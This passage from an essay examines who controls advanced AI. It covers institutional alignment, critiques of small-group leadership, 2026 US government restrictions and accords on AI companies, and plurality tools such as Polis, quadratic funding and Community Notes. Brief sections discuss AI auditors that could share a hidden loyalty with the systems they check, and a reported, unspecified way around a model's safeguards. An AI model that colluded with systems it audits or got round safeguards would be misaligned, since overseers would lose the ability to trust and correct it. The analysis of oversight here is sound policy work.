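### Who the society belongs to

One company could own even a society of very different agents, just as it could own all of Drexler's AI services. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation or state may contain many people and still have a single legal standing and act collectively. They mean this as a model for groups of agents, but it also shows how many minds can serve one power. A company with a hundred million agents that argued productively and carried out its board's decisions would be plural in their sense, and it could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.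 Farrell and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in the centralised ownership of large models, which may let the owners keep most of the gains from other people's writing.

Evans and colleagues do address power. They think that training by human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to match, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They instead propose "institutional alignment", in which agents would have well-defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury, which allow a courtroom to work whoever fills them. An AI at the labour department might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one belonging to the courts might check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They draw on the founders of the United States to argue that no concentration of intelligence,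 human or artificial, should regulate itself.

The complaint that human feedback doesn't scale is only half right. Correcting one model corrects every copy of it, but feedback can miss problems that arise when agents interact. Roles and rules are a sensible way to address those problems.

The principle that nobody should regulate themselves is sound, and it counts against relying on the debate inside a single model. It also means that who fills each role matters more than Evans and colleagues suggest. A courtroom does not work if the prosecutor employs the judge. The *Federalist* essay of 1788 that they cite argued that each branch of government should have its own interests and as little say as possible in appointing the others. An AI auditor has no ambition or salary of its own to protect, unless its developers give it something similar. If the same company supplies both the auditor and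 the system under audit, one hidden loyalty or shared blind spot could make both fail at once.

This proposal would limit power only if the agencies had auditors from different suppliers, access to the systems they check, and the authority to stop those systems. Governments could get that access and authority only by law, and a company that was already far ahead might resist. Evans and colleagues say little about how to set this up in an industry where a few companies own the leading models.

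They also warn that belief in a single machine mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But many policies against concentrated power don't depend on that belief. For example, the safeguards Davidson and colleagues recommend against coups would make as much sense for a crowd of agents as for one mind.

The argument is much stronger on cognition than on power. Good thinking, in people and probably in machines, benefits greatly from questioning and different points of view, and AI has inherited much of its ability from human society. Neither fact determines how many independent parties will control the resulting AI systems. Finding that out would require counting the owners who can refuse an order or switch a system off.

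## The case against transformation led by a small group

Critics of a transformation led by a few people give at least four reasons why a small group shouldn't decide for everyone, even if it owns the AI systems and could switch them off. They argue that the people affected have not agreed to the transformation, a small group cannot know what many communities need, its mistakes are hard to undo, and whoever pays for a technology shapes what it does. These arguments can succeed or fail separately. For example, a wise and well-informed group might still have no right to decide for everyone.

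All four appear in some form in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). Seven people wrote it, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and E. Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen, and James Evans, who later argued that intelligence grows as a society.

### Competition, autonomy and centralisation

Siddarth and colleagues call their target "actually existing AI", meaning the goals and spending of the leading companies, which in 2021 were OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. They object to three features of it:

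- **Competition with humans:** companies measure progress by whether machines match and then surpass people.
- **Autonomy:** they want machines that work without human input or oversight.
- **Centralisation:** a small group of engineers ends up directing a great deal of money and making most of the decisions.

On this account, centralisation follows from the goal of building a machine that equals people on its own, so nobody had to aim at it. Given that goal, the achievement looks more impressive the more resources go into the machine and the fewer people help it. Wikipedia could never count as a success by that standard, however useful it is, because it depends on volunteers. The main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues calculate that this is roughly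 the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

The comparison is loose, because Microsoft's money paid for much more than GPT-3 and Gosplan planned a whole economy. Centralisation also has a simpler cause, which is the expense of training large models. A company that only wanted to build assistants for nurses would still need huge data centres if bigger models made better assistants. Competition and autonomy may well encourage centralisation, but cost probably explains more of it.

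Siddarth and Nabben argue in *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy* that hope and fear can also concentrate control over AI. Someone who expects superhuman AI either to end all want or to kill everyone will think it reasonable to gather enormous resources to build it and to keep tight control of the result. They call this outlook an eschatology, a doctrine of the last things. Siddarth and colleagues want "an ecology rather than an eschatology", in which many kinds of technology develop side by side and none of them is final. They refuse to name a single correct alternative because that would repeat the mistake. The religious comparison may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it is not evidence that the forecast is false.

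### Consent

The argument from legitimacy runs:

1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that will greatly change their lives.
2. Decisions about advanced AI will greatly change almost everyone's life.
3. A few executives, investors and officials make those decisions, and most of the people affected never gave them the authority.
4. So they have no right to make them alone.

Premise 1 is too broad. The makers of washing machines changed hundreds of millions of lives without asking permission, and few people mind, because each household could choose whether to buy one. The premise is much more plausible for effects that people cannot decline, such as a catastrophe or a score that every lender uses. Siddarth and colleagues describe automated scores that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance, often with no explanation and little chance of appeal.

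The size of the group matters less here than who authorised it. A cabinet of twenty ministers can decide for millions of people if voters can remove it, but a company has no authority over anyone other than its shareholders, even if it has a million of them. The cabinet's authority covers only its own citizens, though, which is a problem when a few countries build a technology that affects people in all the others.

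In 2021, Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to citizens, so that everyone would share in the wealth from AI. Siddarth and colleagues don't find such promises credible from companies that do little about the balance of power in their own systems. Even if the companies kept the promise, the payments would give people no more say in what the companies build.

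### Local knowledge

A second argument would apply even to leaders whom everybody had chosen:

1. Deciding well what AI should do requires knowing how many different communities live and what they want.
2. Much of this knowledge is local, and people cannot easily pass it on to a central group.
3. So a small group will decide badly for many communities, even with good intentions.

Siddarth and colleagues rely on the history of Soviet planning, where planners could not see enough detail to carry out their plans and in practice left many decisions to local people. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, which covers more than 1.3 billion people, is a better example for technology because it also shows what central design can achieve. According to *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), Aadhaar and the payment services built around it brought financial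 services to hundreds of millions of people who had no bank account. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of them lost food rations or pensions, and the failures fell hardest on low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. Local knowledge could prevent some of these failures, because a shopkeeper doesn't need a fingerprint to identify someone he has known for years.

AI might weaken premise 2, because an AI company hears from its users every day in their own words, whereas Soviet planners worked from reports by factory managers. Siddarth and colleagues seem to exaggerate when they claim that recording even one student's preferences over a semester's possible timetables would take more space than all the computers on Earth have. Choosing 5 courses out of 2,000 gives about 265 trillion timetables, and a large data centre could store a ranking of them. But no student has such a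 ranking in her head. People often discover what they want by trying things and arguing with one another, so the preferences a central group wants to collect may not exist yet, and better data gathering doesn't solve that problem.

### Undoing mistakes

The argument from correction starts from the near certainty of error:

1. Nobody will introduce a technology this new without serious mistakes.
2. If one group decides for everyone, its mistakes reach everyone at once, and no one can point to a place that chose differently.
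3. A group with that much power can also ignore complaints.
4. So its mistakes will last longer and do more harm.

Suppose ten regions have to decide how to use AI in their courts, and any decision has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If one authority decides for all of them, there is a 20% chance that all ten end up with bad courts. If they decide independently, an average of two go wrong, so the expected harm is the same at first. But the chance that all ten fail is only about one in ten million, and the regions that chose badly can copy those that chose well.

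Weyl and colleagues give a reason to take premise 3 seriously. Much of people's protection from their governments comes from the effort that government action takes. Officials can investigate only so many people at once, so they tend to drop the weakest and most spiteful cases. AI removes this protection by making investigation easy. They therefore propose permanent records of every government decision made with AI, and public legal AI that would let citizens challenge those decisions as quickly as the government makes them.

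But many independent actors can also make a mistake permanent. A company needs only hours to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. So premise 2 does little to support the case without premise 3. A small group that has to answer to courts and voters might correct itself faster than many independent actors could.

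### Who pays for the research

The last of the four arguments is about what gets built in the first place:

1. A technology can usually develop in several directions, and some of them help ordinary workers more than others.
2. The people who fund the research largely decide which direction it takes.
3. A few companies fund most of the work on advanced AI, and they favour machines that replace people.
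4. So AI will replace people more, and help them less, than it would if more people controlled the money.

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo support premise 1 by comparing two periods in the United States. They separate displacement, in which machines take over tasks, from reinstatement, in which new technology creates tasks for people. Between 1947 and 1987 the two roughly balanced, and workers' share of national income held steady. In the following thirty years displacement outpaced reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation. As Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge, this automation did not use the tools that people now call AI, so the figures show that the balance can change but not that AI companies have changed it.

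Siddarth and colleagues also argue that human-level ability is the worst possible target. A machine about as good as a person at a task mostly replaces that person for a small gain in output, whereas a far worse one threatens nobody's job and a far better one offers something new. They prefer projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which gave medical researchers an ability they lacked. This is a good case for working on tasks that people can't do, but it is less helpful for bookkeeping, because a program has to reach the human level before it can become far better than any bookkeeper.

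Acemoglu still holds this view. Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026) reports that he and his co-authors attribute the emphasis on replacing people to businesses, which expect it to cut costs, and to the AI community, which regards a machine that exceeds all human capabilities as its highest goal. He says that researchers never took up the alternative of AI that complements people.

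"Never" is too strong, since AlphaFold came from DeepMind, one of the three laboratories that the 2021 paper criticises. It is also hard to sort technologies into the two kinds in advance. Translation software, for example, takes work from translators but also lets small exporters write to buyers abroad. Siddarth and colleagues listed Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, among the alternatives to autonomous AI, but within a few years companies had developed such assistants into agents that write whole programs with little help. Even a well-intentioned public funder might have started with a tool for programmers and ended up with a replacement for some of them.

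### Claims that have aged

*How AI Fails Us* appeared about a year before ChatGPT. It argues that the pursuit of human-like general intelligence is unproductive, is already slowing productivity growth, and consistently fails to bring the prosperity it promises.

This has held up poorly as a judgement on usefulness. Companies built large language models the way the paper criticised, with small teams, enormous computing budgets and general ability as the goal, and the public adopted them quickly. Siddarth and colleagues also stressed that different tasks need very different designs, but the spread of the transformer to text, images and speech has so far counted against that idea.

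The claim about productivity is harder to assess. Jacobin's *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation* (2026) cites Acemoglu's calculation that AI has had little effect on productivity and is unlikely to have much in future. That could be right even though people find the tools useful, just as electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades. But the paper went further, claiming that this kind of AI was holding productivity back. The slowdown it describes began in the 1970s, long before anyone spent much on AI, so AI cannot be the main cause.

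Two of the seven have since changed their emphasis. Weyl and Evans, writing in July 2026 with Chris White of Microsoft, assume that AI capability is advancing far faster than the institutions that govern it. They call for "reverse alignment", the redesign of institutions, laws and skills so that societies can use powerful AI safely. In 2021 the seven proposed putting the money into other kinds of technology, while Weyl, Evans and White mostly want to prepare society for the kind the companies are building.

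The arguments about consent, knowledge and correction don't depend on the outdated claims. If anything, they become more pressing when AI is useful, because control over it then gives people more power. The argument about direction is weaker without those claims. If human-like AI had been a dead end, almost any other use of the money would have been better. Now a critic has to show that another direction would have produced more or led to a fairer distribution, and Siddarth and colleagues admit they have no measure of the combined value of the alternatives.

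### Critics within transhumanism

Siddarth and colleagues trace the vision they oppose partly to Kurzweil and Bostrom. But some of the strongest advocates of humanity going beyond its present limits also rejected the idea that a few people should go first.

In a passage that the blogger Corrigan quotes, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin compares humanity to a tree and condemns the racist ideal of one branch taking all the sap while the others die. The gates of the future and the way into "the super-human", he writes, "will open only to an advance of all together", not to a privileged few or to one chosen people. Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

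This rules out leaving people behind, but it doesn't clearly rule out leadership by a few, since a small group could guide an advance in which everyone takes part. Teilhard de Chardin's view also fits poorly with pluralism. In *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, he describes the drawing together of mankind as irresistible and imagines a future in which all join in one direction. Siddarth and colleagues want many branches that keep dividing, and they insist that no course of technology is inevitable.

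James Hughes set out the democratic version of transhumanism most fully in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He wants governments to check that enhancements are safe and to make them available to everyone, so that longer lives and better memories are not limited to a separate class. His proposal addresses consent and unequal access, but it would not by itself give a national health ministry the local knowledge it lacks.

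The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has tried to decentralise AI itself. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs by different developers can buy one another's services with a digital token. He hopes general intelligence will emerge from a network that no company owns.

Siddarth and Nabben are sceptical of "decentralized AGI" of this kind. Blockchains, the shared ledgers on which such markets run, often give members votes in proportion to their tokens or computing power, so rich members can dominate a network even without a central server. Siddarth and Nabben also object that automated coordination leaves out human disagreement and deliberation, which they regard as the point of self-government. Goertzel's network would do more to spread ownership than to give the public a say.

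### Speed, danger and trustees

Broad participation may be too slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in June 2026 that AI capabilities were growing exponentially while institutions moved at their usual pace. A citizens' assembly that deliberates for two years could advise on systems that nobody uses any more. Participation can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Weyl and colleagues recall that most of the "smart city" coalitions of officials, engineers and planners formed just over a decade ago struggled to deliver. Experts from different fields often find they disagree about which problem they are trying to solve.

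Emergencies call for quick decisions by a few people, but others can authorise those decisions in advance. Firefighters may pull down a house without consulting the neighbours, but a law gives them that power and a court can review how they used it. The pace of AI is also partly a choice. A company that finds democracy too slow could wait for it, though the company can fairly answer that if it were the only one to wait, a rival would make the decision instead.

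Danger is a stronger reason for letting only a few people make some decisions. In the example of the ten regions, each mistake harmed only the region that made it. Suppose instead that ten groups each have a system that can design a deadly virus, that each has an independent 20% chance of letting the virus escape, and that one escape harms everyone. The chance of disaster is then about 89%, compared with 20% if only one group has the system. With technologies like this, each additional independent group increases the risk. Siddarth and Nabben attribute the wish for tight control to eschatological thinking, but this calculation doesn't depend on any belief about the singularity.

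Many countries can oversee a technology that only a few groups hold. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus, and the member states of the World Health Organization review what they do with it. A similar arrangement for AI would restrict access without letting the holders set their own rules. It would be harder to run, because an AI model is easier to copy than a guarded virus and far more people want to use one.

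A more ambitious reply is that a small group has no right to impose its own values but should act as humanity's trustee. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal for the builders of a superintelligent AI. According to LessWrong's summary, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky was exasperated when readers took him to mean that programmers should give an AI their own philosophy. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he says the procedure has to draw on "the whole human species".

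Having an AI act on what people would want is a serious answer to the argument from knowledge, because the AI would take account of more people than any parliament has ever consulted. It is a weaker answer to the argument from consent, because most people can be asked what they want. A surgeon may operate based on what an unconscious patient would want only because the patient cannot answer.

The builders would also keep much discretion. A devout woman who learned much more about the world might lose her faith or deepen it, and their method of extrapolation would determine which of these counts as the real her. They would have to decide how many people must agree before a wish counts as shared, and whether to include children or animals. If the AI is powerful enough to carry out the result everywhere, nobody may be able to correct a bad choice afterwards. No one yet knows how to build such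 a procedure.

Ordinary trustees have less power than a small group leading a technological transformation would have. A central bank's few governors set interest rates for millions of people, but a legislature wrote their mandate and can change it. This suggests a more modest form of trusteeship, in which a few experts run a dangerous technology on terms that other people set.

### Who decided in 2026

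On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government published no detailed case of its own.

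The government and Anthropic settled the matter in private. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government first let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side described the technical changes. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland describe the government's intervention as its most significant in an AI company up to then, and note doubts about whether export law allows it. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, and said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

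An elected government has a better claim to make such a decision than a company does. But this government acted through a private letter and gave no public reasons, and customers abroad had no vote. The episode is also a partial counterexample to the argument from correction, since officials reversed a highly concentrated decision in eighteen days. They reversed it after talks with the executives of a company worth $965 billion. A small firm in Nairobi that had built its product on Fable 5 would not have had that access.

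In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Critics of small-group leadership have reason to welcome a slower pace, since it would leave more time for public participation. They can still object that the heads of a few companies were choosing the speed.

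On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord allows for later regulation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

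Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm also describes the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group is due to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. This lets a wider range of people give advice, but it doesn't let them make the decisions.

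Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies meet these deadlines. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the reported terms lets an auditor, a legislature or the public stop a release.

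## Plurality and its tools for cooperation between groups that disagree

Anyone who objects to a few people steering a technology has to explain how millions of people who disagree about most things could steer it instead. Weyl and Tang's Plurality is probably the most developed answer, and some of the tools it recommends have been in use for a decade.

### A philosophy of groups

*Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022) contrasts the programme with two other visions of technology. One is the AI singularity, in which a single general intelligence pursues goals on behalf of all humanity. The other comes from Web3, the movement around blockchains, and celebrates "sovereign individuals" who free themselves from social institutions. Weyl objects that the singularity vision treats humanity as a single whole, while the Web3 vision treats it as a collection of separate individuals. Both leave out the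 churches, unions, towns and professions to which people belong.

Weyl's alternative combines institutional and epistemic pluralism. Institutional pluralism is the view that groups matter in their own right, and that no single group, whether a nation or the human race, should stand above all the others. Epistemic pluralism is the view that no single rational method can find the best social order, which leads him to reject technocracy, or rule by experts. He points out that even academic fields start from contradictory premises. Economists begin with individuals and scarce private goods, while sociologists begin with collective ones. He would let such fields keep dividing and fund bridges between them, instead of hoping for one theory that absorbs them all.

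Weyl condenses this into five principles:

- **Recognition:** give groups a standing beyond the sum of their members.
- **Subsidiarity:** leave a matter to the group it mainly concerns.
- **Neutrality:** use rules that every group can accept as fair.
- **Cooperation across diversity:** give a proposal more weight if different groups support it, even when the number of supporters stays the same.
- **Adaptation:** change the list of recognised groups as society changes.

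Weyl differs from many earlier pluralists in his emphasis on adaptation. Lebanon's constitution divides positions of power among religious communities, which tends to preserve those communities as the units of politics. Weyl also mentions the statistician Corrado Gini, who designed a system of representation by industry for Mussolini's Italy. To avoid such results, Weyl insists that groups must answer to their members and that new groups must be able to form.

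The tools mostly put the fourth principle into practice. Weyl's simplest argument for it is that people with the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred members of one congregation is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who have little in common. For the same reason, copies of one AI model that share a blind spot are poor at checking one another.

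This works well for questions of fact and shared goals. It is much weaker when groups want incompatible things, because a statement they all accept may avoid the issue. For example, no statement about slavery that both American planters and abolitionists supported in 1850 would have freed anyone.

Weyl and Tang developed the programme in their 2024 book *Plurality*, which they wrote with dozens of contributors and released without copyright. *Description and Summaries*, an outline of the book, compares social diversity to potential energy because it can erupt in conflict or be used to drive progress. The book's technologies range from direct communication between brains to voting systems and markets. Close contact builds understanding but includes few people, while a market connects billions who learn almost nothing about one another. Weyl and Tang hope technology can ease this trade-off.

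Advocates of plurality use Taiwan as their main example. Weyl wrote in February 2022 that it had lost fewer than a thousand people to Covid. But Taiwan also had strict border controls, and its death toll passed 10,000 later that year, so the early success is weak evidence for digital democracy. The individual tools provide better evidence.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a website for large public conversations. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), its designers were responding to communication difficulties during Iran's protests of 2009–10 and the Occupy Wall Street movement of 2011. Participants read each other's short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone, which removes most opportunities for quarrels.

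The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some statements, so it estimates the missing votes. It then reduces the table to a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters, which are the opinion groups. Nobody has to declare a party or religion. Participants can see which statements are typical of the people who disagree with them.

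To rank the statements, Polis multiplies each one's rate of agreement in all the groups. If 80% of one group and 70% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores only 0.19. If the two groups are the same size, average support is 75% for the first statement and 57.5% for the second, so the score punishes division much more than an average would. (For small samples, Polis adds one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary "disagree", so three agreements out of three count as 80%.)

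The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this formula is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. One small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously. This protects minorities, but it could also give a near-veto to any faction organised enough to vote as a block.

The score also depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that any single division may miss important disagreements. Dividing a conversation about transport into drivers and cyclists, for example, might hide a conflict between rich and poor within each group. They also show that multiplication can reward a lopsided result, using an example in which a group of 70 and a group of 30 vote on statements that each get 60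 votes in total.

| Supporters in the group of 70 | Supporters in the group of 30 | Product of the rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis would rank the second statement higher, although most of the larger group does not support it. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, scores each statement by the lower of the two rates, so it would rank the first higher.

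Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants. For every other statement, they split the participants into those who agree with it and those who don't, and measure how well the statement being scored does on both sides. They then average the results. In one version, a statement scores highly if its supporters disagree with one another about most other things. In tests with data from French presidential elections and a Polis conversation, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those produced by Polis's own method.

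### What happened in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis grew out of a 2014 protest in which demonstrators occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with China. Afterwards a minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers that included Tang, for a better way to consult the public. Its members created vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with meetings between officials and the people a law would affect.

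In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, whose drivers competed with taxis but had no taxi licences. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, one siding with the taxi drivers and the other with Uber. Over about four weeks, people on both sides wrote statements that could win wider support. One of the most successful, with about 95% agreement, was that the government should use the dispute to make the taxi industry offer service as good as Uber's. Officials, taxi associations and Uber then discussed the results in a meeting that anyone could watch online.

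The government followed much of this. In 2016 it created a new class of taxi that could take bookings by app and did not have to be yellow. But Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines, and came back two months later with licensed rental-car companies. The consultation gave ministers a policy that both sides could accept, but the company complied only after ordinary law enforcement.

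vTaiwan's organisers reported that by August 2018 it had dealt with 26 issues, about 80% of which had led to decisive government action. That would be a good record for any public consultation, but the organisers decided what counted as decisive, and officials chose issues on which they were ready to act. Most of the issues were about the digital economy, such as online alcohol sales and rules for financial start-ups, and nobody used vTaiwan to settle Taiwan's relationship with China.

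The government had no duty to bring an issue to vTaiwan or to accept the result, and its use of the process later declined. Weyl and colleagues describe a partial remedy. Taiwanese ministries have trained civil servants, called participation officers, who keep citizens involved while officials design and carry out policies. This makes consultation a routine part of government, though a hostile government could still abolish it.

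### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding deals with money instead of opinions. It is a way to pay for public goods, such as free software or a park, that benefit many people whether or not they contribute. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that donors give what they like to each project, and that a sponsor then adds enough for the project to receive

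(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives $100. The donors have spent the same amount in both cases, but the sponsor adds $9,900 in the first and nothing in the second.

The formula comes from an analysis of free riding. Suppose 100 neighbours would each gain 2 cents from every extra dollar spent on a footbridge. The dollar is worth spending because it brings them $2 in total, but a neighbour who gives it gets back only 2 cents. Under quadratic funding, if all of them have given the same amount, a small extra gift from one neighbour raises total funding by about 100 times as much, so she gains about $2 for each dollar she gives. She will keep giving until another dollar of spending is worth only 1 cent to her.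 Spending ought to stop there, because that dollar is then worth exactly $1 to the 100 neighbours together.

Buterin and colleagues prove that this works in general, but they assume that donors act separately and selfishly, that wealth is already fairly distributed, and that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires. The last assumption soon fails, because doubling the number of $1 gifts from 100 to 200 raises the sponsor's share from $9,900 to $39,800. They therefore suggest paying only a fixed fraction of the full match. At one-tenth, the project with 100 small gifts would receive $1,090, still far more than the project with one large gift.

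Gitcoin, a platform that mainly funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since about 2018. It sets a budget for each funding round and scales down all the matches to fit. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) examines two rounds from late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. The main categories of project reached the budget limit in less than four days, after which any extra match for one project reduced the matches for others.

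### Discounting gifts from friends

Quadratic funding is also easy to cheat. If the sponsor pays one-tenth of the full match, a person who poses as 20 donors and gives $1 under each name spends $20 and gets back at least $40. So the system needs a reliable way to check that each donor is a different person.

Real people can also collude. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, collect $1 million at the same match rate and divide it equally. But a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of her share, so the cartel may fall apart unless its members can watch one another. Close friends are harder to deter because they trust each other. Pasquini found that at least 20% of the contributions that Gitcoin's project teams made to other projects were reciprocal. Some of these probably reflected honest admiration, which makes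 it hard to write rules against reciprocal giving.

Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, starts from the fact that the full match is a sum over pairs of donors. Two people who each give $90 to a project generate a match of 2 × √90 × √90 = $180. He proposes multiplying each pair's match by

M / (M + T)

where T measures how much the two give to the same projects, and M is a number that the organisers choose. If M is 10 and the pair give to nothing else together, T is 90 and the multiplier is one-tenth. Their match falls from $180 to $18. If they had each given only $1, the multiplier would be 10/11, and they would keep $1.82 of a $2 match. However much two conspirators put in, they can never extract more than 2M, or $20.

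One reader objected that this would penalise people who have never met but all care about the climate. Buterin answered that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less. This answer works for a village or a church, but not for strangers who have independently reached the same conclusion. The formula treats both groups alike because it uses only data on where the money went. Another reader noted that conspirators could avoid the discount by never funding the same project themselves and persuading outsiders to do so instead.

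Gitcoin now mostly uses a related repair. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a version that places donors in groups according to the projects they support, and increases the match when gifts come from different groups. Between late 2023 and the time of their study, Gitcoin ran 38 rounds and distributed about $4.5 million. Organisers chose the new method, or a blend of old and new, in 32 of those rounds, which gave out around $4 million. (That is 84%, although the abstract gives the figure as 89%.)

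Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six had found the original method too favourable to popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest. All eight thought the new method distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since advertising was less effective and a gift no longer guaranteed a larger match. One had seen donors lose influence because they independently agreed about which projects were good.

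These results are encouraging but come from a small sample, and Weyl was assessing a method he helped design. The method's popularity shows that it solved a problem for the organisers, but nobody measured whether the funded projects turned out to be more useful.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) introduced in 2021, is by far the largest test of these ideas. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate the notes. The software uses past ratings to place each rater on a scale of opinion. It then estimates how much of a note's support comes from the note's slant and counts only the rest. A note therefore stays hidden if thousands of raters on one side like it but none on the other side do.

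Weyl and colleagues write that the notes roughly halve the resharing of posts, but this is true only after a note appears. Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% from that point, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most sharing had happened before the note arrived. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts overall, and they also blamed the delay.

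Published notes are usually accurate. In a 2024 study of notes about Covid vaccines, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But according to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, fewer than 10% of the notes that volunteers write ever appear on X. Many of the rest are surely poor or unnecessary. Others are probably true but unwelcome to one side, and the requirement that both sides agree will hide many of these on the most divisive subjects. The requirement makes published notes trustworthy, but it also delays them because agreement takes time.

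### Public input into the rules for AI

In 2023 Anthropic tried to let the public write the rules for an AI model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, co-founded by Divya Siddarth, lead author of *How AI Fails Us*. They recruited about 1,000 Americans to roughly match the adult population and asked them on Polis how an AI should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

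Anthropic's researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, or constitution. It overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

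So public input did not make the model worse. The two opinion groups disagreed over whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and over whether it should value individual liberty above collective welfare. Because the process sought agreement, neither statement went into the constitution. A model still has to respond when a user asks about these issues, and its response then depends on its developers' choices instead of public input.

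Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, though it later took one principle about disability rights from the exercise. In its 2025 work on "collective alignment", OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers from its models, and checked their preferences against its own rules for model behaviour. Participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes and decided against others.

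In both cases the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and kept the final decision. A company can learn from such input that it has misjudged the public, but the input gives the public no power to overrule the company. Giving the public's advice authority would require a commitment that somebody else could enforce, such as a law that makes a company adopt the result of a consultation or explain to a regulator why it hasn't.

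### Who takes part

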